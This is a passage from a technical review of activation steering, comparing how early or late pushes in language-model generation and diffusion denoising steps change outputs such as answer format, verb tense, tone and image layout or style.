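| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the push raised the average length of an answer from 17 to 83 tokens. Steering randomly chosen features gave only 26% accuracy. In one example, the most likely first tokens without steering were numbers and symbols such as "16" and "$". Steering made "Let", which often opens an explanation, the most likely first token.

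In the timing experiment, He and colleagues raised either the best feature or the top ten in Llama-3.1-8B. Both accuracy and length fell as the push moved to later steps. With one feature, the benefit dropped sharply after the first step and soon almost disappeared, while with ten it declined more gradually.

This is among the most direct measurements of a closing window in text. Every push lasts one step, so the decline can't come from a shorter steering span. Moving a single push made a large difference here, as we would expect if the first tokens determine what kind of answer follows. It made no difference in the three-token example because the tokens there did not influence one another.

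The shape of the curve is hard to apply to other texts, however. Some unsteered answers end after about three tokens, and no push can help after that. If half the answers had ended before step 5, the average gain in accuracy would fall from 49 points to about 24, even if a push at step 5 worked as well on the remaining half as one at step 1. Once the model has written "16" as its answer, the text itself also largely fixes the outcome. No single early token completes a hotel review, so its window could stay open much longer.

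The features and their strength were also tuned for the first step, which favours early pushes. A different feature might work better at step 10. The choice of direction matters even at the first step. On Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary difference in means raised accuracy from 8.4% to only 16.2%, compared with 74.0% for the selected features. The window also depends on the push, since accuracy declined more slowly with ten features. The curve is therefore a lower bound on what steering can achieve at later steps, for one model and one set of problems.

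### What carries a brief push forward?

A push can affect later tokens through the cache or through the words it makes the model write. Openings such as "Sorry" and "Let" suggest that much of the effect comes through the words. Zhu and Zhu note that their experiments can't distinguish this explanation from one in which the push creates a lasting internal state that guides the rest of the text.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) looked for such a state within the computation of a single token. They used function vectors, which are made by averaging the outputs of a few attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. Adding the vector can make a model perform the task when the examples in its prompt are scrambled. The researchers added the vector at one layer and subtracted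 it at a later one. If the model had quickly converted the push into a state of its own, the effect should have remained after the subtraction.

Subtracting the vector at an early layer removed the task-specific effect in all 14 combinations of model and direction tested this way. Much of the effect survived only when the subtraction came late, at layers 22–24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 18–25 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. At those depths, unrelated vectors could also change the answer. The experiment thus gives no sign that an early push becomes self-sustaining. But "early" here refers to layers, not tokens. The vector can affect the keys and values at all the layers between its addition and its subtraction, and the experiment does not test how later tokens use them.

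In another experiment, Shih and colleagues found that a changed activation can redirect later tokens even when the text stays the same. They trained a Qwen model on a puzzle in which each move changes a state and the model writes down the new one. They then edited the activations at one written state to encode a different state, without changing the written token. In two versions of the puzzle, the model calculated the next state from the edited value in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after random edits. In the first version, blocking one attention connection from the edited token removed 94% of the effect, so most of it evidently passed through attention to the stored activations.

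When the model wrote the whole sequence of states itself, the final answer followed the edit in 72% and 85% of cases. By then the text also contained new states calculated from the edited one, so the written tokens may have carried the change from there. Models that had not learned to write the intermediate states did not use the edited value in this way. The cache can therefore carry a push, but this may depend on training that makes the model read a particular position.

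The evidence from ordinary maths reasoning points more towards the text. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) shortens reasoning by steering a model away from rechecking its work. It uses one network to describe an activation in words and another to turn a description back into an activation. At 35 points where a model was about to express doubt, Vitenko replaced the prediction of doubt in the description with a continuation of the solution. The steering direction is the average change this made to the reconstructed activations, and VERS adds it at paragraph breaks from token 256 onwards.

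On the full GSM8K test, VERS cut the number of tokens Qwen3-1.7B wrote by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. On competition problems, it cut tokens by only 14% and lowered accuracy by 7 points. Accuracy may have dropped more here because harder problems need more of the checks that VERS suppresses.

To see whether the edits stayed active in the cache, Vitenko fed 789 steered answers through the model again, with and without steering. The text was the same both times, so any difference in later predictions had to come from the edited activations. For 99.1% of later tokens, the probability changed by less than 20%. So in these answers, the effect of steering seems to have passed from one paragraph to the next mostly through the written text.

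The remaining 0.9% could still matter, because it amounts to nine tokens in a 1,000-token answer, and one of them might be a forking token. Many tokens in a calculation are almost certain whatever the cache contains, so an average over all tokens can hide an effect on the few uncertain ones. VERS steers repeatedly at paragraph breaks, so the test does not measure how well a single push at the last prompt token would persist.

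In a smaller test, Vitenko applied a single weak push just before paragraphs that originally began with "Wait", then let the model write 60 more tokens. The share of continuations whose next paragraph began with doubt fell from 96.5% to 74.2%, compared with 94.1% for a random push of the same size. This shows an effect on the next paragraph, but not how long it lasts.

In an earlier test with steering at every paragraph break, VERS removed 99–100% of the detected doubt throughout the first 50 paragraphs, so the effect of repeated pushes did not fade. This is further evidence that the small late effects Scalena and colleagues found need not mean that steering fails in long texts. However, because steering was on throughout, the earlier paragraphs may have helped keep doubt out of the later ones.

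The weak effect of the cache in VERS also contrasts with Berg and Kaiser's experiment, in which steering only the cached passages shifted a model's later choice. The difference may be that this choice depended on the steered passages, just as the next state in the puzzle depends on the edited one. A calculation may depend less on what is stored at an earlier paragraph break.

Prefix Steering could then work differently in different tasks. A refusal may need only its opening words, while a format required in the last line may depend on what is stored in the cache at the last prompt token. Berg and Kaiser's method of rebuilding the cache without steering could test this. If the final line still has the intended format, the words alone were enough to produce it.

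## Does steering still work later in a text?

When He and colleagues applied a single push after the first step, it soon lost its effect, but some of their unsteered answers ended after about three tokens. In a longer text, many features appear much later, and steering can still change them until the model writes them, even if most of the text already exists.

### Just before the verb

Steering English verbs is a small-scale example of this. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters towards a different tense (past, present or future) or aspect (such as "is driving" instead of "drives"). For each tense and aspect, they computed a direction from labelled sentences and added it to the model's activations at one layer.

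They first steered at every generated token. When the prompt asked for any sentence at all, 94% of one model's outputs and 96% of the other's were well formed and had the intended tense. When the task called for a different tense, the best result was 73%. Steering at every token also tended to change the subject. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B answered three such prompts with a sunset, a sunny sky and a company policy. When steered towards the present tense, it described a 25-year-old all three times.

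Klerings and colleagues then varied which tokens they steered. In one example, Llama had to repeat the sentence "It is snowing" while they steered it towards the past tense.

| Where the push acts | Output |
|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | It is snowing. |
| "It", the token before the verb | It was snowing. |
| "is", the first token of the verb | It is snowing. |
| The newest token at every step | It was a day… |

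A push while the model processes "It" can replace "is" with "was", because the model is then computing the probabilities for the next token. One token later, "is" is already in the text, and "snowing" fits either tense. A push on the last prompt token is too early because it mainly affects the choice of "It", which is the same in both tenses. Any effect that push left in the cache was too weak to change the verb. Steering at every step did change the tense, but it continued after the verb and disrupted the rest of the sentence.

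At this strength, steering could change the tense at only one token position. The same position worked when the model had to turn "It was snowing" into the present tense. The evidence is thin, since the comparison of positions covered only two tenses and three examples for each of two tasks. Steering the last prompt token more strongly might also have worked, as Prefix Steering often did for a format at the end of a long answer.

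A text usually has many verbs, and a verb can come late in its sentence. If a hotel review reaches "The room that my sister had booked for us in March" at token 90, the tense of the main verb is still open. Each new verb opens another window for steering, even though the earlier verbs are fixed.

### Features that appear once and features that build up

Unlike the tense of a single verb, tone depends on every sentence. This reference uses its own simple calculation to show how this affects the window. Suppose a review has 100 tokens and its tone is the average over all of them. Suppose also that steering shifts each steered token by the same amount and doesn't affect later ones. The review has a star rating at token 60, which steering can change only if it starts by that token.

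| Onset (steering continues to the end) | Share of the full effect on tone | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 100% | Full |
| Token 51 | 50% | Full |
| Token 61 | 40% | None |
| Token 91 | 10% | None |

Steering that starts at token 51 can have only half of its full effect on the tone, but it can still have its full effect on the rating. At token 61, it can no longer change the rating. It can change the tone somewhat until the last token, but it may become too weak to reach a particular target before then. For example, if a review needs at least 30% of the full effect to count as negative, steering has to start by token 71.

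In a real review, the rating would also depend on the words before it. After 59 tokens of praise, a low rating is unlikely without steering, so steering must change the model's probabilities more to produce one. Steering can still produce a low rating until the model writes the rating.

Whether late steering can work also depends on whether the target requires something or forbids it. A review that has to mention the swimming pool can do so in its last sentence, but one that must not mention it fails at the first mention. Similarly, one insult may be enough to make a text toxic, so steering meant to keep a text clean has to work before every possible insult.

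### Steering only some of the tokens

Since tone builds up over a whole text, steering may have to continue for longer than it does for a verb. This doesn't mean that every token needs a push. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, fix the share of tokens that a method may steer and compare different ways of choosing them. They write the steered activation at token t as

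h'ₜ = hₜ + mₜαv

The direction v has length 1, and the strength α is the same throughout. The gate mₜ is 1 if token t is steered and 0 if it isn't. The budget p is the expected share of steered tokens, so a budget of 0.2 allows about 20 steered tokens in a 100-token text. All methods use the same direction, layer and strength, and differ only in their gates.

Eshraghi and colleagues find the direction v by comparing texts that show a behaviour with neutral texts. They take the ten sparse autoencoder features whose average strength rises most, add up their directions and scale the sum to length 1. They use a positive α to produce the behaviour and a negative α to suppress it. For the gates, they define u as v when producing the behaviour and −v when suppressing it, so a higher hₜ·u always means the activation is closer to the target.

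Their simpler gate, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), steers the tokens that are furthest from the target:

mₜ = 1 if hₜ·u ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

CFP's threshold τ is adjusted on separate examples until the share of steered tokens matches the budget. If we want a negative hotel review, CFP should mostly leave "the carpet was filthy" alone and steer during "the staff were lovely". But it checks only the current token, so it treats one cheerful word within a complaint the same as the start of a cheerful paragraph.

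### A gate with a memory

Their second gate, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), also takes recent tokens into account. At each token it computes four quantities:

ŝₜ = (hₜ·u − μ) / σ

eₜ = s* − ŝₜ

ēₜ = (1 − β)ēₜ₋₁ + βeₜ

pₜ = p₀ + κₚeₜ + κᵢēₜ, cut off at 0 and 1

The first is the token's alignment with the target, in standard deviations above or below the mean μ of the calibration examples. The shortfall eₜ is the distance from the desired level s*. The leaky integral ēₜ is a running average of shortfalls that gives older ones progressively less weight. CLABS then steers the token with probability pₜ. The constants κₚ and κᵢ determine how strongly the gate responds to the current shortfall and to the running average, and p₀ is adjusted to meet the budget.

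The experiments use s* = 0.75, κₚ = 1, κᵢ = 0.2 and β = 0.2, so the running average covers roughly the last five tokens. As an example, if p₀ is −0.4, a token with average alignment has a shortfall of 0.75. If all earlier tokens were at the desired level, the running average is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, and the gate steers with a probability of −0.4 + 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.38. If the earlier tokens had all fallen short by 0.75 as well, the probability is 0.50. The gate is therefore more likely to steer during a lasting drift than at a single dip, but the current token affects the probability much more than the earlier ones do.

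### When is the feedback loop stable?

Each push changes the alignment of later tokens, which changes the gate's next decisions. A loop like this can overshoot, with too much steering followed by too little. Eshraghi and colleagues study the problem in a simplified model of how alignment responds to steering:

ŝₜ₊₁ = φŝₜ + (1 − φ)b + g·mₜ + ηₜ

Here φ (0 ≤ φ < 1) is the share of a token's alignment that carries over to the next token. Without steering, alignment tends towards b. One push raises the next token's alignment by g. The term ηₜ is random noise with an average of zero. The analysis assumes that φ, b and g are constant and that pₜ never reaches the cut-offs at 0 and 1.

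With a = φ − gκₚ, the loop is stable if

0 ≤ a < 1 and 0 ≤ gκᵢ < (2 − β)(1 + a)/β

The first condition keeps the response to the current shortfall from overshooting, and the second limits the response to the running average. When both hold, the average shortfall settles at a fixed value and its variance stays bounded. Some loops that violate these conditions are also stable.

For the published settings, the first condition reduces to g ≤ φ, and the second holds whenever the first does. For example, if half of the alignment carries over from one token to the next, the first condition allows a push to add at most half a standard deviation. Checking the conditions for a particular model requires estimates of φ and g.

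The shortfall doesn't settle at zero, because the running average forgets old shortfalls. Its final value is

e = [(1 − φ)(s* − b) − gp₀] / [1 − φ + g(κₚ + κᵢ)]

With φ = 0.5, g = 0.3 and b = p₀ = 0, the final shortfall is 0.47 if the gate has no memory and 0.44 if it does. The shortfall is smaller with memory only because the gate steers more tokens, 52% instead of 47%.

In the model, long-run average alignment is b + gp/(1 − φ), where p is the share of steered tokens. This average doesn't depend on which tokens are steered, so the model would predict no difference between the two gates if both had to steer the same share. Eshraghi and colleagues also note that placement can't matter when every push has the same effect. The theorem gives conditions under which the loop settles down, but it can't explain why some tokens are better to steer than others.

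The assumption about the cut-offs is also questionable. With κₚ = 1, a change of one standard deviation in alignment moves pₜ by slightly more than its whole range of 1. If alignment follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the budget is 0.5, we estimate that pₜ stays between the cut-offs for only about 37% of tokens. For the rest, the gate is either fully on or fully off.

### What well-placed pushes achieved

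Eshraghi and colleagues tested the gates on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They steered continuations of up to 128 tokens towards fear or sadness, or away from toxicity, and measured the shift with separate classifiers. When the fewest tokens were steered, CFP and CLABS shifted the text two to three times as much as gates that chose tokens at random or by the model's uncertainty. When about half the tokens were steered, CLABS achieved 89–92% of the full effect on the two emotions. The gates differed less at larger budgets because nearly every token was steered.

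Choosing tokens with CLABS also damaged the text less than steering every token or choosing tokens at random. In one test, Gemma answered ordinary instructions while being steered away from toxicity. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 with steering at every token. With half the tokens steered, it was 23.9 when CLABS chose them and 30.2 when they were chosen at random.

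Most of the advantage came from using the current token. In a test on Gemma with half the tokens steered, a gate with a constant probability lowered the toxicity score by 0.12. A gate that used only the running average lowered it by 0.15, one that used only the current shortfall by 0.21, and the complete CLABS gate by 0.24. The complete gate's 0.03 advantage over the shortfall-only gate is only slightly larger than the standard deviation between runs (about 0.02), so the benefit of adding the running average is uncertain.

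Part of the advantage may come from a safeguard that all the gates share, which keeps the activation's component along v between 0 and 40 after each push. In the fear experiments on Gemma, each push has strength 30, so a token whose component is already 25 can gain at most 15, while a token at 5 can gain the full 30. A gate that selects the least aligned tokens can therefore apply more total steering with the same number of pushes.

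These results support steering throughout a text when the feature is spread over it, but they don't show how well steering works at token 100. The classifiers scored each continuation as a whole, and none of the gates used its entire budget on the first tokens. Prefix Steering often works well with one or five tokens, so comparing these gates with a gate that uses its whole budget at the start would show whether steering later improves the results.

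### Uncertain tokens are not always the right ones

Another approach is to intervene where the model is unsure how to continue. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, choose tokens by their entropy:

H = −Σ_w p(w) ln p(w)

where p(w) is the probability of token w coming next. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and high when many are plausible. At high-entropy points, Hu and colleagues change the model's output probabilities instead of its activations. They found the best balance of alignment and efficiency when they steered 20–80% of tokens. For strong base models such as Qwen3, steering 20% was enough to match or surpass versions that had undergone extensive further training.

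In the experiments by Eshraghi and colleagues, the entropy gates were among the weakest at small budgets. These gates used only the entropy criterion from the method of Hu and colleagues, which also includes a trained value model and a search over several samples.

The entropy gates also acted one token late. A model's uncertainty about the next token can be measured only after the final layer, when it is too late to steer at a middle layer in the same pass. In the snow example, the model might be uncertain between "is" and "was" while it processes "It". An entropy gate would then push at the following token, after the model has chosen the verb, where the push towards the past tense had no effect. Hu and colleagues avoid this delay by changing the output probabilities directly. The entropy gates' poor results may therefore be partly due to the delay, not only to the choice of uncertain tokens.

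Even without a delay, uncertainty is an imperfect guide to which tokens are forking tokens. A model may give "damp" and "musty" similar probabilities when either word leads to the same verdict.

### Inserting a sentence into the reasoning

Researchers can also intervene late by adding text. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a map made of text characters, reasoning before each move. At many points in the reasoning, the researchers made it choose a direction immediately and recorded the probabilities of the four options. The preferred direction typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning.

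They then inserted the sentence "Looking at the grid again, the correct move here is" followed by the direction of the model's second choice. In the table, confidence is the probability, before the insertion, of the move that the model eventually made in the original run.

| Confidence before the insertion | Model switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
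| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A similar sentence that named no direction changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the switches depended mainly on what the sentence claimed. Even when the original move had a probability of at least 0.95, one sentence usually reversed the choice.

Confidence tends to rise as the reasoning continues, so it is hard to separate from position in the reasoning. The sentence's effect had a rank correlation of −0.42 with confidence and −0.44 with position. When Okcu and colleagues controlled for position, the correlation with confidence shrank to −0.18. Confidence still seems to matter apart from position, but less than the table suggests.

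The model also had to choose immediately after reading the sentence and could not reconsider. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which nine models could continue reasoning after an intervention. The researchers took solutions that had led to correct answers and altered them at a point 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. The changes included inserting a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact or a passage from Wikipedia. Each model then completed the altered reasoning eight times.

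In most cases, more than half of the completions still reached the correct answer, often because the model detected the problem and returned to the task. Early changes tended to do more harm than late ones, possibly because a late insertion follows most of a correct solution, which the model can still use. Random characters and encyclopedia passages don't point to any particular answer, so these tests mainly show how easily an answer can be disturbed. They are weaker evidence of whether a late sentence could steer the model to a chosen answer.

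Exact timing may matter little if the inserted text is explicit and appears repeatedly. In tests from August 2026, inserting steering sentences at random points in the reasoning usually worked better than inserting the same ones where certain phrases suggested unwanted behaviour. The random method could also insert sentences more often, because it didn't depend on those phrases appearing. Neither method had much effect when a model refused a request almost at once, since there was little reasoning left to change.

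### Why a sentence and a vector are hard to compare

Okcu and colleagues also tried activation steering on the same task, adding a direction associated with the intended move to at most the last 12 tokens of the reasoning. This produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, exactly as often as a random direction. The figures for text and activation steering don't measure the same thing, so they don't show that text still works at a point where activation steering no longer does.

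The inserted sentence names the intended move, while the vector is only an estimate of a direction that might favour it. Okcu and colleagues point out that they had no direction known to work on this model. Cox and colleagues had little success in steering gpt-oss-20b, although their method often worked on other models. The vector may therefore have failed because of the model or the direction, rather than because it was applied too late. Okcu and colleagues also replaced all the activations at these tokens, at one layer, with those from a case with a different preferred move. The model then switched to that move in 20.8% of cases.

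The sentence is also a much larger intervention than the vector. It adds about 20 tokens, which the model processes at every layer and can attend to at every later step, while the vector changes at most 12 existing tokens. If the model would have given each token of the sentence a probability of 0.2, forcing it to write the whole sentence takes 20 × ln 5 ≈ 32 nats. That is more than eight times the minimum needed to raise an outcome's probability from 0.01 to 0.9. Nobody has compared the sentence and the vector with their sizes matched on this scale.

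We also can't compare the 62.5% for confident choices with the 89–92% that CLABS achieved. The 62.5% is the share of individual forced choices that switched. The 89–92% is the average shift in the emotion score of a whole text, as a percentage of the shift from steering every token.

A sentence inserted into the model's reasoning need not appear in the final answer, but a complaint about damp inserted into a hotel review becomes part of the review. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the review must be entirely in the model's own words.

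## At which denoising steps can an image still be changed?

In Stable Diffusion, steering could reliably move objects only during about the first 20 of 50 steps. The dog on the beach could in principle still move from left to right at step 26, unlike a word in a text, but steering could no longer move it reliably. Steering could change a picture's style for longer, though in the last ten steps it could change little more than texture.

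Researchers knew before these experiments that timing matters. *SDEdit* (Meng et al., 2021) edited pictures by adding noise and then denoising them, much as in the forward-reverse experiment. The more noise was added, the more of the picture the model redrew.

Timing also matters for classifier-free guidance, which most image models use to follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the network runs once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

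F_guided = F_empty + w(F_prompt − F_empty)

With w = 7.5, guidance multiplies the difference between the two predictions by 7.5. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues (2024) found that guidance was harmful in the earliest steps, helpful in the middle and largely unnecessary at the end. On 512 × 512 ImageNet images, limiting it to a middle interval of noise levels improved FID, a common measure of image quality, from 1.81 to 1.40 (lower is better).

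### Reading the layout during the first step

*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) compares steering at different stages of denoising in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model's denoising network is a U-Net, whose first half compresses the picture into coarser and coarser grids and whose second half expands it again. Skip connections carry detail directly from the first half to the second. At the bottleneck between the halves, the grid has only 8 × 8 positions, with 1,280 activations each.

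The prompt enters through cross-attention blocks, where positions in the picture attend to the words. Tinaz and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on what three of these blocks add to the residual stream, with separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last steps. One block is at the bottleneck, and the other two are on either side of it. Each autoencoder turns the 1,280 numbers at a grid position into 5,120 features, of which at most 10 or 20 are active.

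To label the features, they generated pictures from 40,000 prompts and used other vision models to outline the objects. They named a feature after an object if the area where the feature was active overlapped enough with that object. The active features at each grid position then give a rough map of where the objects will appear.

On 5,000 new prompts, the bottleneck features in step 1, computed before the network had finished its first estimate of the noise, predicted the outlines with an overlap score of about 0.26. This score is the area shared by the predicted and actual outlines, divided by the total area they cover together. Two regions of equal size with this score share about 41% of their area. The predictions improved until about the middle of generation and then levelled off, partly because the reference outlines were imperfect.

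The DDIM sampler usually adds no fresh noise, so the outcome without steering is fixed from the start, as in flow matching. Some of the layout can already be read with the autoencoders in the first step.

### Moving an object and changing the style

For the spatial edits, Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture. They took all the features whose labels include the object and changed the bottleneck block's contribution Δ at each grid position:

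Δ' = Δ + β‖Z‖ Σd inside the chosen quarter

Δ' = Δ − Σd elsewhere

Here Σd is the sum of the features' directions, ‖Z‖ is the length of the autoencoder's feature vector at that position, and β sets the strength of the edit. For each global edit, which was meant to change style, they added one feature's direction at every position. They used three features, which represented a cartoon look, sea and sand, and paintings.

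They divided the 50 steps into an early, a middle and a final stage of roughly 20, 20 and 10 steps. The spatial test used ten objects, including a bee, a book and a dog, and all four quarters of the image. For the style test, they used 1,000 prompts and counted an edit as successful if it brought the picture any closer to the intended concept, as measured by the image-text model CLIP. The last column gives LPIPS, which measures how different the picture looks before and after the edit, where 0 means identical.

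| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edit successful | Average gain in CLIP similarity | Visible change (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

(These are the values in the paper's tables. Its running text swaps the early and final success rates for style.)

The chance level for the spatial edits is 25%, because an object that never moves is already in one of the four target quarters. Assuming that objects already in the target quarter stayed there, steering moved the object to the target in 73% of the other cases in the early stage, 13% in the middle and none at the end.

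Even the 13% is uncertain. If the researchers tested each combination of object and quarter once, 35% is 14 pictures out of 40, and chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in ten. Some of the successes may not be movements. In one middle-stage example, steering a book towards the top left turned a teacup there into a book and left the original book in place.

### A separate window for each feature

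These results suggest that each feature of a picture has its own window. At step 26, the dog will probably stay on the left, but steering could still turn the photograph into a cartoon. At step 45, steering might change the grain of the sand. The order fits the theory of critical windows, in which the features that make the largest difference to the picture settle first.

The comparison between stages isn't perfectly fair. The final stage has half as many steps as the others, which partly explains its weak effect. For the spatial edits, β was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. These values apply to different autoencoders, so they don't directly measure how strongly each stage was steered, but stronger steering in the middle might have moved more objects. It would probably also have damaged more pictures, since the middle-stage edits already caused visible distortions.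 Tinaz and colleagues suspect that the early edits needed a high strength because the skip connections and the guidance pass with the empty prompt both bypass the steered block.

The style experiments also varied the steering strength. In the final stage, even strong steering towards a cartoon look caused only small changes in texture. This is better evidence that the window had closed than a failure at a single strength would be, but it covers only one feature at one block.

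A random change would bring a picture closer to a concept about half the time, so the style success rates of 69% and 78% are less impressive than they look. The stages differ more clearly in the average gain in similarity, which was about three times as large in the middle stage as in either of the others.

### When a push comes too early

The early style edits changed the pictures the most, but they mostly rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style. Per unit of visible change, the middle and final edits gained about five times as much similarity to the intended concept as the early ones. The final edits still failed because they changed the pictures too little.

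The likely reason is that steering one step of image diffusion affects later steps only through the picture. In an early step the picture is mostly noise, and the network removes any fine detail it can't distinguish from noise. Brushstrokes added at step 5 would therefore disappear, but a change to the large areas of light and dark would remain and could lead to a different layout.

The choice of features may also have contributed. Tinaz and colleagues picked the style features by inspecting examples from the middle step, then looked for features with similar labels at the other two steps. The features at the first step were less specific, since the objects in each label were less closely related. A more specific cartoon feature might have worked better at that step.

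So this kind of style edit can be made too early as well as too late. This doesn't contradict the proof that the reachable set can't grow, because the early edits stop before the middle stage.

In *SteeringDiffusion*, Wu and Summa (2026) trained a small network that turns the prompt into 8 to 64 numbers and uses them to scale and shift the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.5. A fixed schedule suppresses the steering in the early denoising steps and increases it towards the end. Across four art styles, raising the overall strength always brought the pictures closer to the style and further from their unsteered versions. The same trade-off appeared for the two styles tested on SDXL, a larger model.

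This confirms that late steering can change style while keeping much of the content. It also worked better here than the final-stage edits did in Stable Diffusion 1.4, perhaps because Wu and Summa trained their adapter for this purpose and its schedule increases gradually. But they chose the late start by design, and these experiments don't compare it with an early one.

### The best direction changes with the noise

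A push may also fail at some steps because its direction no longer fits. In *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026) found that late steering worked far better than early steering in one case, even for a coarse feature. They steered a model that generates 32 × 32 pixel images towards one of ten classes, such as dogs or ships. Each run had 100 steps, and a separate classifier checked the results.

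| Steps steered | Pictures in the target class |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 94.3% |
| First 50 | 24.2% |
| Last 50 | 90.2% |
| Last 30 | 75.6% |
| Last 20 | 60.8% |
| Last 10 | 35.2% |

Chance is 10%. The first 50 steps and the last 50 steps have the same span, but the decline over the last four rows reflects both a later start and a shorter span.

Steering in the first half of the steps did badly partly because Wang and colleagues learned the direction from labelled photographs with a little noise added, then used it at every step. Directions learned at low and intermediate noise levels were similar, but they had much less in common with those learned at high noise levels.

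A simple model explains why. Suppose two classes of pictures form bell-shaped clouds with the same spread. Let δ be the difference between their averages, Σ the variation within each class, and σ the noise-to-signal ratio, which compares the strength of the noise with how much of the picture remains. Wang and colleagues prove that the best direction for telling the noisy classes apart is proportional to

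(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹ δ

where I is the identity matrix. If the features vary independently, each one has a weight of δᵢ/(νᵢ + σ²), where νᵢ is its variance within a class. For example, suppose dogs and ships differ by 10 in overall shape, which has a variance of 100, and by 1 in surface texture, which has a variance of 1. Without noise, the weights are 0.1 for shape and 1 for texture, so the direction consists mostly of texture. At σ = 10, they are 0.05 and about 0.01, so it consists mostly of shape. The two directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.29, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

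For the noisiest steps, Wang and colleagues therefore used a different signal. They made a simple statistical estimate of the clean picture for the target class and another for all classes, then pushed the picture itself along the difference. Together, the two methods reached 96.6%. The failure in the first 50 steps is therefore better evidence against that one direction than against early steering in general.

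A fixed push that started with 30 steps left still produced the target class in three-quarters of the pictures, so the class could still be changed long after the halfway point. But the test measured only the class, and the window for changing it could be shorter if we also require good image quality.

Several studies of diffusion transformers, which have replaced U-Nets in many newer image models, also found that activations change over time. Before passing activations to a sparse autoencoder, *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) rescales and shifts them by an amount that depends on the denoising step. This reduced the reconstruction error on new images by about 17%. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes a related tool for the model FLUX.1-schnell. Its networks for the text activations had twice the error, or needed several times as many active features, when they weren't given the step. *Residualized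 Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) instead gives each feature its own time course over the whole generation.

Huang and colleagues report that these models work from coarse to fine, but their experiments don't compare edits that start at different steps. *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (2026) tests a method for removing a concept from images and varies the step from which the steering vector is taken. Vectors from early or late steps still removed the concept to some extent, but they also changed the image's structure or details considerably. Steering at a different step may therefore require a new vector. Otherwise, it would be unclear whether steering failed because the window was closed or because the vector didn't suit that step.

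### Switching the prompt partway

Changing the prompt avoids this problem, because the model itself interprets the new words at each noise level. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025), Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues began with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person" and later switched to "a realistic photo of an old person". A vision-language model checked whether the finished picture showed an old person. They tested every possible switching step, using about 800 combinations of concept and context and five models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. They used only starting noise that didn't already lead to the concept.

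This comes close to directly measuring a window of controllability, with prompts as the admissible interventions. The new prompt stays in place until the end, so switching earlier also gives it more steps to act. In all five models, later switches were never more successful on average than earlier ones. These windows have a closing step but no opening step, as we would expect when an intervention that starts early can continue.

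Weather, season, time of day and colour had to be introduced early, and their success rates fell from 70% to 50% within relatively few steps. Age and gender could still be changed until the middle of denoising. Timing also depended on context, and the switch had to come unusually early to put a horse in a living room. A single number for "objects" or "people" would hide these differences.

Style was among the features that had to enter early, which seems to contradict the result for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the two experiments measured success differently. Tinaz and colleagues counted any increase in similarity, while Sammani and colleagues required the finished picture to show the concept clearly enough for a model to recognise it. Smoother lines and flatter colours added halfway through could increase similarity without making the picture a recognisable cartoon. "Style" may therefore consist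 of several features, some of which depend on the overall composition and can only be changed early.

### Early and late steering in newer transformers

Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) compare early and late pushes more cleanly in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*. They studied models improved with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's pictures and adjusts its weights to raise the scores. They tested whether fixed steering vectors could reproduce the improvement in the model as it was before this training. The vectors differ between layers and between the two halves of generation, but are the same for every prompt and every position in the picture. On six image models, the vectors recovered 90–96% of the gain.

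Meral and colleagues also applied the vectors during only one half of the 40 steps in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They scored the images on whether the requested text appeared legibly and on predicted human preference.

| Steps steered | Gain in legible text | Gain in preference score |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 0.325 | 1.416 |
| First 20 | 0.309 | 1.155 |
| Last 20 | 0.044 | 0.244 |

Steering only the first half of the steps achieved 95% of the full effect on text and 82% of the full effect on preference, compared with 14% and 17% for the second half. The halves are equally long and each has its own vectors, so neither had to use a direction meant for the other. The shapes and positions of letters evidently depend on the early steps, when the picture is still very noisy, which is surprising if we think of letters as fine detail.

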